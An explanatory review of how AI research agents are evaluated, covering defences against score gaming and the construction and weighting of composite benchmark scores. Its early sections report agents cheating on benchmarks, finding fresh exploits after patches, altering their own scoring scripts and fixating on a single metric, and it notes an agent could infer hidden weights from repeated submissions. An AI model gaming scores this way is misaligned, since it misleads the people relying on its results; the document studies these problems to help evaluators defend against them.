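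On one task, the private scoring script failed every test case if a single case crashed. One rewrite fixed this, and the final agent's code includes the patch. The fix seems legitimate, but it shows that the agent's code could affect its own grade. The patch may account for some of the rise in the grade, though it wouldn't explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found in AIRA2 that using a separate score for selection made very little difference once the visible score was reliable. Keeping the two scores separate is still sensible, but nobody has shown that it usually brings a large gain.

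### Warnings, reviews and audits

The easiest defence is to tell the agent not to cheat. Prasad and colleagues found that such a warning in BAITBENCH made little difference on average, but its effect varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4's cheating rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

BAITBENCH also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, 56.3% gamed the score with this instruction and 55.6% without it. An earlier trial on PostTrainBench had looked promising, but three runs per condition were too few to draw conclusions from. Two of three runs cheated when the instructions contained no rules against it, and none of three did when the agents also had to log their experiments.

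Specific rules may work better than general warnings. In another small trial on PostTrainBench, agents cheated in four of five runs after Prasad and colleagues removed the rules against particular exploits, compared with none of four runs with the rules in place. The runs also differed in length and in the model they trained, so the evidence is only suggestive. Agents still broke these rules in the main PostTrainBench study.

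An audit doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. Prasad and colleagues had a third judge, GLM-5.2, reassess the runs, and it agreed with the original two on 96.4% and 93.5% of them. But the judges' instructions named the shortcut in each task, while an auditor of real research would usually have to find it first. The agreement between judges doesn't show how well they would find shortcuts themselves.

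Reviewing code before a run can detect problems and prevent wasted effort. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of automated research on Amazon's book recommendations, during which a second model read each training script and corrected it before the run. In its first use, the reviewing model fixed 14 faults, one of which would have left most of the GPUs in an eight-GPU job idle for over ten hours.

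These were engineering faults, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer would catch gaming, which Anthropic's code monitor for its automated alignment researchers looks for. But the costs work in the same way. If a run costs $C$, a fraction $p$ of runs are bad, and the review catches a fraction $d$ of those, it pays for itself when its own cost $c$ satisfies

$$c < p\,d\,C.$$

In the Amazon project with the longer runs, each run took 9 to 19 hours, and infrastructure faults affected 18% of them. If each fault wasted a nine-hour run and the review caught half of the faults, the review would save computing time as long as it used less than 49 minutes per run. The other project's runs took 6 to 52 minutes, so the team let bad changes run and then reversed them. This calculation leaves out the harm if someone later relies on a false result, which could justify a review even when runs are short.

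None of these checks deals with luck, which requires repeated measurement. The best recommendation model in the expensive project included a customer's next purchase in its top six suggestions 6.90% of the time, 1.82 times the rate of the hand-tuned version. When Chandran and colleagues tested the same model on 11 different dates, the average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times, so the improvement was real but smaller than the headline figure, which came from the best date.

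### When the metric leaves something out

Amazon's cheaper project shows a problem that hidden data can't solve. The agent had to sort millions of books into a hierarchy of clusters, and it was scored on how similar the books in each cluster were. It found that it could raise its score by allowing more and smaller clusters, and at the deeper levels many clusters ended up with only one book. Such a hierarchy would still be useless to customers if it were tested on hidden books, but it would score just as well.

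Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation. They limited the number of levels and reported other measurements, including how well clusters matched genres and how many books a typical cluster contained. They also explained to the agent why each measurement mattered, and a person checked the results between runs.

The extra measurements helped only partly. The agent took them into account, and the human researcher spotted problems sooner, but the agent still had a single score to maximise and never questioned it. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, no solution met the targets for similarity, genre and cluster size at the same time.

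Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflict and designed a separate step to process the clusters afterwards. They may be right, although a failed search doesn't prove no solution exists. Reporting several measurements was still valuable because it revealed the conflict. With only the similarity score, the project would have looked like a steady success.

They also state that the expensive project could not suffer from metric fixation, because it had only one metric. That follows from their definition, which requires competing criteria. But a project with one metric can still neglect something important, and it has no second measurement to reveal the problem.

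### Does hiding data only move the pressure?

Some evidence supports the objection that, despite these defences, an agent will push harder on whatever it can still see. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, agents found new exploits after each patch. In the Quran study, two of the three Codex runs still reduced the visible error to below 0.01 after the loophole was closed. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that their changes altered how the agents over-optimised but not their drive to do so.

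However, the extra optimisation in the Quran study did no apparent harm. Codex's general method worked better on hidden data than Claude's, so the last part of Codex's search was at worst wasted effort. When the scorer was locked, Atinafu and Cohen's unscripted agents didn't switch to another exploit either, and still never tried to read the test data. This shows that blocking one exploit doesn't always push agents to another, though it is weak evidence about today's much more capable agents.

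The objection is strongest where the visible score can still rise without any real improvement. Hiding test answers makes memorising the visible ones pointless, so the agent has to raise its visible score another way, which may mean finding a better method. If the hidden data share a shortcut with the visible data, the agent can still exploit it. If the metric omits something that matters, as in Amazon's book clusters, hiding more data does not help.

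The process that modifies an agent can also overfit to a score hidden from the agent. In AIDE², the research agent can't see the private grade, but the loop that rewrites the agent can. Akhbari calls the harm from the resulting selection bias the "overfitting tax". Adding another private score delays the problem only until someone uses that score to make repeated choices.

### What the defences cost

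Atinafu and Cohen found that scoring with a clean external copy made their unscripted agents' runs 25% to 31% longer. Using both defences added only about 2% to the runs of control agents that made no changes. The extra time is acceptable for most evaluations, though it means fewer experiments in a fixed period.

Hiding data also leaves less for training. AIRA2 never trains its final solution on the 20% of labelled data it sets aside, which would matter more on a small dataset. Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, since halving the chance error requires four times as many runs.

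Bertran and colleagues found that giving agents less informative feedback can have almost no downside. They told agents only whether each attempt was an improvement. Submission caps are more restrictive, since only a very low cap worked in the weak-to-strong study.

Much less is known about how often these defences reject honest work. Atinafu and Cohen report no false accusations in 960 control runs, but the control agents did nothing, so there was no honest work to misjudge. In 11 of the 240 control runs with no defences, the reported score differed from the reference score even though nobody had touched the scorer. A cruder detector that treated every mismatch as cheating would have wrongly flagged those 11 runs, nearly 5% of the 240.

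Strict requirements can also reject everything. If Amazon had made its three targets pass/fail requirements, all 15 runs would have failed, including the one whose similarity score was double that of the hand-tuned version. A rule against any change to the evaluation would have blocked AIDE²'s repair of its broken scoring script. An agent that finds such a fault needs a way to report it, so that a person can decide whether to fix the scorer and regrade the earlier results.

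## How are several measures combined into one score?

Building a composite score requires deciding how to put the components on a common scale, which rule to combine them with, and how much weight to give each one. Governments and international bodies have made these decisions for decades to rank countries on things like innovation or sustainability. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Most of its advice also applies to research agents. The main difference is that an agent can try 700 changes to its code in two days to see which ones raise its score, so it will find a composite's weak points much sooner than a country could by changing its policies.

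### Putting scores on a common scale

A speedup, an accuracy and a forecast error have different units, so evaluators convert each one into a normalised score before combining them. ResearchGym (Garikaparthi et al.) uses the simplest conversion. It divides the agent's score by the score of the reference solution, which is the method that was removed from the original paper. A result of 1.0 means the agent matched the paper.

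A ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on where the scale's zero is. If guessing gets 50% of the questions right and the reference gets 90%, an agent that guesses scores 0.56, which looks like more than half of the reference's achievement. The ratio also depends on whether it compares right answers or mistakes. If an agent gets 95% right and the reference gets 97.5%, the ratio of their accuracies is 0.97, yet the agent makes twice as many mistakes. In a similar example from the OECD handbook, a country's composite score for temperature and humidity rises very slightly from one year to the next when temperatures are in Celsius, but falls when they are in Fahrenheit.

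Measuring the share of a gap that the agent has closed avoids both problems:

$$x = \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

Here $s$ is the agent's raw score, $s_0$ is a baseline, and $s_1$ is either the best possible score or a strong reference. MLRC-Bench's scale from 0 to 100 and the performance gap recovered in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study both work this way. The result is the same whether the evaluator measures accuracy or error.

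Composite indices of countries often take $s_0$ and $s_1$ from the worst and best scores in the table. The OECD warns that one extreme score can widen the range and leave the other scores close together. A new entrant can also change the scores of all existing entrants, so fixed reference points are safer for a leaderboard that keeps growing.

A straight line still treats every point of improvement as equally valuable. Bespoke Labs uses curves instead in AutoResearchExam. With a baseline reward of zero, each curve has the form

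$$r = \frac{u}{1+u}$$

where $u$ is the agent's progress as a multiple of the reference solution's progress. Matching the reference gives $u = 1$ and a reward of 0.5. The definition of $u$ depends on the metric:

- For metrics with no fixed limit in either direction, such as the points earned in a game, $u = (s-s_0)/(s_{\text{ref}}-s_0)$.
- For positive metrics that can grow by large multiples, such as speed, $u = \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{s-s_0}{s_{\text{ref}}-s_0}\right)$.
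- For metrics with a known best value, such as accuracy, $u = \log(d_0/d)/\log(d_0/d_{\text{ref}})$, where $d$ is the distance that remains to the best value and $d_0$ and $d_{\text{ref}}$ are the same distance for the baseline and the reference.

The table compares the three methods for a task where the baseline is 50%, the reference is 90% and the best possible score is 100%.

| Accuracy | Ratio to reference | Share of gap to 100% | AutoResearchExam curve |
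|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

On the curve, going from 95% to 99% earns as much as going from 50% to 60%. This seems fair if the last few points are the hardest to get, which is the reason Bespoke Labs gives. But it also means that a few lucky answers near the top can noticeably raise the reward.

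The formulas for bounded and unbounded metrics both treat any score below the baseline as zero. Without this rule, one very bad result can greatly lower an agent's average, as happened to one agent in MLRC-Bench. But the rule also gives an agent that made things much worse the same score as one that did nothing.

### How a reference point changes the weights

The choice of reference affects how much each task counts. Suppose a composite gives two tasks equal weight and scores each by the share of the gap between a baseline and a reference that the agent closes. The baseline is 50% on both tasks, and the reference is 80% on task 1 and 70% on task 2. After someone publishes a better solution to task 1, the evaluator raises that task's reference to 98%.

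| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on task 1 | 74% | 62% |
| Accuracy on task 2 | 58% | 64% |
| Composite with the old reference | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Composite with the new reference | 0.45 | 0.475 |

Agent B now leads, although neither agent has changed and the weights are still officially 50:50. In a weighted average, each raw point on component $i$ adds $w_i/(s_{1,i}-s_{0,i})$ to the composite, where $w_i$ is the weight. Widening the gap on task 1 from 30 points to 48 makes each raw point on that task add 37.5% less to the composite. The evaluator could have produced the same ranking by keeping the old reference and changing the weights to about 38:62.

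The same thing happens with ratios. ResearchGym takes its references from published papers, so each point of raw score counts for more on a task whose paper reported a low score. An evaluator who publishes weights should therefore also publish the reference points, and rescore old results whenever a reference changes.

### Five rules for combining components

Once the components are on a common scale, the usual way to combine them is the weighted arithmetic mean, and the main alternative is the weighted geometric mean:

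$$A = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\qquad G = \prod_i x_i^{w_i}$$

The $x_i$ are the normalised scores and the weights add up to one. An evaluator can also take the lowest component score, average each solution's rank on the components, or disqualify any solution that fails a gate. These rules can be compared on an uneven solution that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 on three equally weighted components, and an even one that scores 0.4 on all three.

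| Rule | Uneven solution | Even solution | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.417 | 0.400 | Uneven |
| Geometric mean | 0.262 | 0.400 | Even |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.40 | Even |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | Uneven |
| Gate of 0.2 on every component, then arithmetic mean | Disqualified | 0.400 | Even |

With the arithmetic mean, a gain on one component can always make up for a loss on another. An agent that starts from the even solution can raise its score by losing 0.35 on the third component to gain 0.2 on each of the others. This may be a good trade if the components are accuracies on three similar tasks, but it is a bad one if the third component measures whether anyone can reproduce the results.

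The OECD handbook points out that people usually choose weights to express importance, but in an arithmetic mean the weights determine how much of a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another. If one component has twice the weight of another, a one-point gain on it offsets a two-point loss on the other. A gain on one component also raises the total by the same amount whatever the other components are. In research, the value of a gain often does depend on the other components. For example, a careful analysis is worth very little if the experiment never ran properly.

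The geometric mean pushes an agent towards its weakest component. A small gain on component $i$ changes the score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i} = \frac{w_i\,G}{x_i},$$

so in the uneven solution, a gain on the component at 0.05 is worth 12 times as much as the same gain on a component at 0.6. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Adding one point to a low component raises the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point gain raises the second country's by only 4%.

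If any component is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, however much the other components improve. If two components are zero, raising only one of them still leaves the score at zero. A search loop that keeps only edits that raise the score would discard all of these improvements. This problem is common because many normalised scales assign zero for matching the baseline, which is where an agent usually starts.

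An evaluator can add a small constant to every component, but the choice of constant strongly affects the result. For scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, adding 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.155, and adding 0.1 gives 0.366. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to chance when a component is near zero. If the other two components are 0.6, an increase in the third from 0 to 0.01 raises the composite from 0 to 0.153.

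The minimum is stricter still. It suits cases where failing on one component makes the whole result useless, but it gives a search little guidance. From 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, an agent has to improve all three components before the score rises. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also biases the result downward, whereas picking the best of many attempts biases it upward. If three components have the same true value and their scores have independent chance errors of the same size, the minimum is too low by about 0.85 standard errors on average.

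Average rank needs no common scale, and extreme scores can't distort it. But it ignores the size of each lead, so beating a rival by 0.001 counts as much as beating it by 0.3. It also depends on which other competitors are included. In one of the OECD's examples, seven indicators rank four countries, each earning 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. Countries a, b, c and d get 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. If d is removed and the other three are rescored with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, c has 8 points, b has 7 and a has 6, which reverses their order. The same could happen on a leaderboard based on average rank when somebody withdraws a weak agent.

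Comparing two solutions at a time avoids some of these reversals. The OECD discusses methods that prefer whichever of two options does better on more indicators, which lets the weights act as measures of importance. But such comparisons can be circular. Suppose three versions of a program score (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.3). On two of the three components, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A loop that accepted any edit that improved most of the components could cycle through these versions forever.

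### Gates with fixed tolerances

*SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used gates in a large search for ways to reduce a coding agent's token use without making it less capable. A research agent revised the harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and controls what text it sees. An ordinary weighted score would have allowed large token savings to offset a large loss of capability.

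Before the search began, the researchers fixed the measures of capability, the amount each could fall, and the measures of efficiency. The research agent had no control over any of these. A proposed change had to pass two gates in order:

1. Every capability measure had to stay within its tolerance.
2. At least one efficiency measure had to improve.

The search kept the passing changes that were nondominated, meaning no other candidate was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It began with 152 proposed directions and ended with four changes, which the researchers combined.

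They then froze the harness and tested it on EdgeBench, a benchmark they had not used in the search. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it used 49.0% fewer tokens than the original harness, cost 33.2% less and kept 93.7% of the average score (42.0 against 44.8). With Claude Opus 5, which they had not used in the search either, it kept 94.3% of the score and cost 33.5% less. Liu, Ye and colleagues call this performance comparable. A user who needed the last 6% might disagree, so choosing a tolerance is a value judgement, just as choosing a weight would be.

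Tolerated losses can also add up. Four changes that each lower the score by 1.6% would together lower it by about 6.3%, though each might look harmless alone. If a loop measured each loss against the latest version instead of the original, 20 accepted edits that each lost 1% would leave only 82% of the starting score. The original should remain the reference throughout the search.

The study's measure of cost per point shows why a gate, or minimum acceptable score, is useful. The OpenSquilla harness slightly beats Codex on this measure, at $0.99 per point against $1.01, even though its average score is 24.5 and Codex's is 34.7. A gate would prevent a low-scoring harness from winning because of its low cost. Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers uses a capability gate.

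A gate gives an agent no credit for exceeding the threshold, so the agent has a reason to use up whatever loss the tolerance allows. A solution whose true performance is just below the threshold will also pass a noisy test nearly half the time, and an agent with many attempts will eventually get one through. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can retest passing solutions on fresh data or set the threshold slightly above the level needed.

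Sometimes the evaluator can report the measures separately and let readers weigh them. Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), a set of more than 2,400 problems in scientific research, reports each agent's score alongside its cost and marks the agents that no other agent beats on both. In its first results, Ai2's own agent scored 53.0%, while a simple agent using GPT-5 mini scored 31% at about four cents per problem. A search loop can also keep several nondominated candidates, as SoL-Pi's did, but somebody still has to choose one.

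### Where do the weights come from?

Equal weights are the most common choice in composite indices. They are simple and hard to manipulate, and they make sense when there is no good reason to favor one component. But the OECD stresses that weighting components equally is still a choice of weights, and equally weighted components can affect the score unequally. In the study of Quran recitations, equal weighting meant that which agent looked better depended on a single recording.

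Equal weights can also count the same thing twice. If two of three components measure nearly the same ability, that ability gets two-thirds of the weight. A high correlation between components suggests double counting but doesn't prove it. In an OECD example, two business indicators, internet use and having a website, had a correlation of 0.88, but someone still has to judge whether they measure the same thing.

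#### PaperBench's tree of requirements

Experts can set the weights instead. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) did this in *PaperBench*, which asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, they wrote a rubric with one of its original authors. The rubric is a tree that starts with the whole paper, splits it into its main contributions, and keeps splitting until each requirement is specific enough to grade as pass or fail.

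Every requirement has a weight relative to the others under the same heading. A language model judge marks each of the smallest requirements as 1 or 0, and each heading gets the weighted average of the scores below it. A small requirement's share of the final score is therefore the product of the shares along its branch. If a heading has 60% of the total weight and a requirement has 25% of the weight under that heading, the requirement is worth 15% of the final score.

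The OECD warns that when each expert divides 100 points among a set of indicators, people become inconsistent with more than about ten. PaperBench has 8,316 small requirements, but its tree kept the job manageable because the experts only had to weigh each item against the other items under the same parent. They set the weights by importance and not necessarily by difficulty, so an agent can't get a high score just by doing many easy things that matter little.

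The 20 papers count equally in the final average, although their rubrics vary in size. One paper has 1,963 small requirements, almost a quarter of the total, but provides a twentieth of the score. Another has 69, so each of its requirements counts, on average, 28 times as much. Equal weighting is reasonable if the aim is to measure success per paper, but an average over all the requirements would give more weight to papers with longer rubrics.

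Only 566 of the requirements, or 7%, check whether the agent's results match the paper's. Another 3,674 check the code, and 4,076 check that it ran. Starace and colleagues note that checking the results would be enough in principle, because replicating a paper means matching its results. They added the other requirements to give partial credit, so that scores can rise gradually as agents improve. Unlike with a geometric mean, a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero, but an agent can score well without reproducing many of the paper's results. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a version that graded only the code and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48.

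Working with the original authors makes the weights more credible, but it took many tens of hours per paper. The weights also depend on who is asked. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

#### 25:25:50 in ARC-Bench-ML

A much simpler set of expert weights comes from Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*. Their benchmark, ARC-Bench, has a core of 25 machine-learning topics, often called ARC-Bench-ML. Two AI reviewers grade each system's code, whether its experiments ran properly, and its analysis of the results. The composite is

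$$C = 0.25\,x_{\text{code}} + 0.25\,x_{\text{execution}} + 0.50\,x_{\text{analysis}}.$$

Liu, Qiu and colleagues explain that they give analysis double weight because it shows the scientific reasoning that separates research from automated scripting. Their reason is sensible and openly stated, but they also built one of the systems being tested, and analysis is where that system has its biggest lead. With some human help, it scored 0.648 overall, 54.7% more than an older system called AI Scientist v2. Equal weights would have reduced the lead to 46%.

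The official weights also give little indication of which component separates the systems. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system scored 86.45 on the same benchmark, compared with 59.6 for AutoResearchClaw running without human help. The table breaks down that lead.

| Component | Weight | EviGraph | AutoResearchClaw | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
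| Code | 25% | 99.0 | 93.8 | 1.3 points |
| Execution | 25% | 88.0 | 56.2 | 8.0 points |
| Analysis | 50% | 79.4 | 44.2 | 17.6 points |

Code has a quarter of the weight but accounts for only 5% of the lead, because both systems score close to the maximum on it. An evaluator could give every component a similar influence by dividing each component's score by its standard deviation across systems. But that would magnify tiny differences on a component where every system scores near the maximum.

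The systems in this comparison may not all have used the same language model. Ren and colleagues state that they all used Qwen 3.6 Plus, but their four figures for AutoResearchClaw are identical to those Liu, Qiu and colleagues had reported with GPT-5.3-Codex. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same four scores, so the figures were probably copied from the earlier paper.

#### Weights from statistics

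Statistical methods for setting weights are meant to remove personal judgement. Factor analysis, for example, groups indicators that rise and fall together and sets weights that reduce double counting. The OECD cautions that these weights correct for overlap and don't measure importance, so an important indicator that is unrelated to the others could get very little weight. The method also needs plenty of data, and most leaderboards have only a handful of agents.

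Weights derived by factor analysis can depend heavily on technical choices. The OECD applied the method to an eight-indicator index of countries' technological achievement. With the same data, one way of extracting the factors gave university enrolment a weight of 0.16, and another gave it 0.02.

Another method, called benefit of the doubt, gives each country the weights that favour it most. No country can complain that the weights were unfair to it, but in the technology index three countries tied for first place. A leaderboard that used this method would have the same problem, since every agent with an unusual strength could end up at or near the top. A third option is to give more weight to components with less measurement error, which makes the composite more stable but risks favouring whatever is easiest to measure.

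The OECD describes weights as essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. For a score that an agent will optimise, it probably makes more sense to ask people directly about trade-offs. "Would you accept ten points less on execution for five points more on analysis?" is a better question than "How important is execution?" because it describes the kind of trade-off a weighted average makes. The handbook's version of this is conjoint analysis, in which people choose between complete scenarios and a statistician works out the weights from their choices. Conjoint analysis needs many respondents, but even a few trade-off questions would show whether 25:25:50 matches what the designers want.

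### Should agents know the weights?

Starace and colleagues hide PaperBench's rubrics from the agents to prevent overfitting, so an agent has to work out from the paper which parts matter most. That is part of the skill the benchmark is meant to test. In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues instead tell agents which sub-task is primary so that the agents concentrate on it.

If agents aren't told the priorities, one may assume that speed matters most and another that accuracy does, and their composite scores will reflect those guesses as well as their ability. In October 2025, Ai2 changed the instructions for AstaBench's literature-search tasks to reflect the scoring criteria more fairly. General-purpose agents then scored higher on one task and had mixed results on another, and the cost of both tasks roughly doubled. The main conclusions stayed the same, but some of the earlier low scores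 had come from the instructions. We can't tell how much of the gain came from better searching and how much from a closer fit to the grading.

The best compromise is probably to tell agents the components and their weights but hide the test data and the detailed checks. The weights are part of the assignment, whereas a list of every requirement a judge will check is more like an answer key. Knowing the weights makes it easier for an agent to neglect a component that is hard to improve, but a gate on that component protects against this more reliably than hiding the weights.

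Keeping the weights secret also fails if the agent sees the composite score after each attempt. Suppose the composite is a weighted average of three components that the agent can measure for itself. Three sufficiently different submissions give it three equations in the three unknown weights, which it can solve exactly if there is no noise. Rounding the score or adding noise would slow this down, but an agent that can submit hundreds of times would still get a good estimate of the weights.

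## How much does the choice of weights change the rankings?

How much the weights change a ranking depends on the component scores, so anyone who has those scores can calculate the effect. Two evaluators can use very different weights and still get the same ranking, but with other scores a slight difference in weights can change which agent comes first.

### When can new weights reverse an order?

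Suppose systems P and Q score $p_i$ and $q_i$ on component $i$, and the composite is a weighted average. P's lead over Q is

$$D = \sum_i w_i p_i - \sum_i w_i q_i = \sum_i w_i d_i, \qquad d_i = p_i - q_i.$$

If P is at least as good as Q on every component, P dominates Q. No $d_i$ is negative, so no non-negative weights can put Q ahead. The ranking can reverse only if each system leads on at least one component. In that case some weights will always reverse it, since an evaluator could put all the weight on a component where Q leads.

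With two components, there is a single tipping weight. Let P lead by $a$ on the first component and trail by $b$ on the second, and let $w$ be the weight on the first. Then

$$D = wa - (1-w)b, \qquad\text{which is zero at}\qquad w^{*} = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

P wins if $w$ is above $w^{*}$ and loses if it is below.

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) is a good example, though it tests shopkeeping rather than research. Seven AI models ran a simulated online clothing store, mostly for 30 days at a time. The composite score gives 70% of the weight to business (growth in the store's net assets), 20% to reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity (staying on the job). Every model scored 1.000 on continuity, so only the other two components can affect the ranking.

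| | Business | Reliability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 |

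The top four models come in the same order on both components, and Muse Spark is last on both. Only Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol can swap places. Gemini leads by 0.042 on business and trails by 0.080 on reliability, so the two tie when business gets $0.080/(0.042 + 0.080) = 0.66$ of the weight shared by those components. If continuity keeps its 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead once business falls below about 59% of the total. When Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, these two models swapped and the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

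The study's check covered only the models. The comparison with people is less robust, because DeepSeek is slightly better than the human experts at business and would overtake them overall if the weight on reliability fell from 20% to below about 13%. The choice of human attempts matters even more. The study kept one selected attempt per task, and using the earliest completed attempt instead would lower the human average to 0.656, behind two of the models.

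With more than two components there is no single tipping weight, but there is a smallest change that closes the gap. Moving a share $\delta$ of the weight from component $j$ to component $i$ changes P's lead by $\delta(d_i - d_j)$. The most efficient way to hurt P is to take weight from its best component, relative to Q, and add it to its worst, so the lead disappears after a transfer of

$$\delta^{*} = \frac{D}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}},$$

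provided P's best component has that much weight to lose. A ranking is fragile if the lead is small compared with the differences between the components.

### PostTrainBench with other weights

Rank and colleagues weight each of PostTrainBench's seven benchmarks by the inverse of what the models' original developers gained from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant:

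$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Official tuning raised the average score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 1.7 to 29.2, and on function calling (writing correct commands for software tools) from 1.5 to 85.0. Weights calculated from all seven gains match the published weights to within rounding, at about 0.23 for AIME and 0.07 for function calling.

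Rank and colleagues explain that the formula gives more weight to harder benchmarks. Dividing by the official gain also turns each score into the share of the gap that the agent closed, so the published composite ranks agents exactly as a plain average of those shares would. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader, closed about 36% of the gap on average. Weighting the raw scores equally would average percentage points instead, and either method is reasonable.

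The formula depends on some odd reference points. The untrained models average 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, because they often fail to answer in the required format. Guessing should get 25%, and using that as the baseline would raise GPQA's weight from 22% to 42%.

The table shows the March 2026 leaderboard recomputed from the published component scores. Ranks among the 22 agent configurations (each a model with the software that runs it) are in brackets. In the few-shot baseline, the untrained models get a few worked examples in the prompt.

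| | Published weights | Equal weights | Published, no function calling | Equal, no function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 (1) | 28.4 (1) | 18.9 (2=) | 20.5 (5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 (2) | 27.5 (2) | 18.3 (5) | 21.7 (3=) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 (3) | 26.5 (3) | 18.9 (2=) | 22.2 (1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2 (4) | 23.2 (4) | 19.4 (1) | 21.9 (2) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 (5) | 23.0 (5) | 18.8 (4) | 21.7 (3=) |
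| Few-shot baseline | 18.1 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 21.8 |
| Agents ahead of the baseline | 5 | 11 | 0 | 2 |

Switching to equal weights keeps the top five in order but raises the number of agents that beat the baseline from 5 to 11. (A sixth ties with the baseline under the published weights.) Dropping function calling changes the results more. Under equal weights, Opus 4.6 falls from first to fifth, and under the published weights no agent beats the baseline, although GPT-5.4 ties with it.

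If the other six benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, function calling needs about 8.4% of the total for Opus to stay first. Opus also leads when all seven are weighted equally, which gives function calling 14.3%. But a change to the published weights that few people would feel strongly about is enough to displace it. The smallest change that does this moves 4.7 percentage points from function calling to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and puts GPT-5.2 first.

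But Opus leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 1.6 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.2, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Across their three sets of runs, the top five agents' composites had standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.5 points. Without function calling, and with equal weights, all five agents are within 1.7 points of each other. The new weights therefore mostly reorder agents that three runs couldn't separate.

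The comparison with the baseline is more informative than the order of the top five. The baseline scores 1.7 on function calling, where Opus scores 75.9. On the other six benchmarks, Opus is ahead on two and behind on four. The component scores are needed to see that, outside function calling, the agents did little better than someone who put a few examples in the prompt.

Function calling is also the most erratic component. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8 with a standard deviation of 50.8, which is roughly what one success near 90 and two failures near zero would give. The judge may have reset some of the failed runs to the untrained model's score because of contamination.

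### A small weight can have a large influence

Function calling has the smallest published weight of the seven benchmarks, but the ranking depends heavily on it because agents differ far more on function calling than on any other benchmark. A benchmark's effect on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores across the systems. The table gives each benchmark's weight and spread for the 22 configurations.

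| Benchmark | Published weight | Standard deviation across agents | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 7.5% | 22.6 | 1.69 |
| Science (GPQA) | 22.5% | 6.4 | 1.43 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 9.4% | 12.5 | 1.17 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 10.6% | 8.2 | 0.87 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 18.4% | 3.9 | 0.72 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 22.7% | 1.3 | 0.29 |
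| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 9.0% | 3.0 | 0.27 |

AIME has three times the weight of function calling but about a sixth of its effect. Under equal weights, function calling has an even larger effect relative to AIME, so removing function calling hurts Opus more.

Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli made the general point about composite indices in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013). They argued that readers take a nominal weight as a measure of importance when it often isn't one. They proposed measuring a component's importance by the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold that component fixed. When the relationship is a straight line, this share is the squared correlation between the component and the composite. For PostTrainBench, it comes to about 0.79 for function calling and 0.09 for AIME. (The shares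 don't add up to one, because agents that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at others.)

The leaderboard is not mostly about hard mathematics, even though AIME has the largest weight. In StoreBench, continuity has 10% of the weight but no influence on the order of the models.

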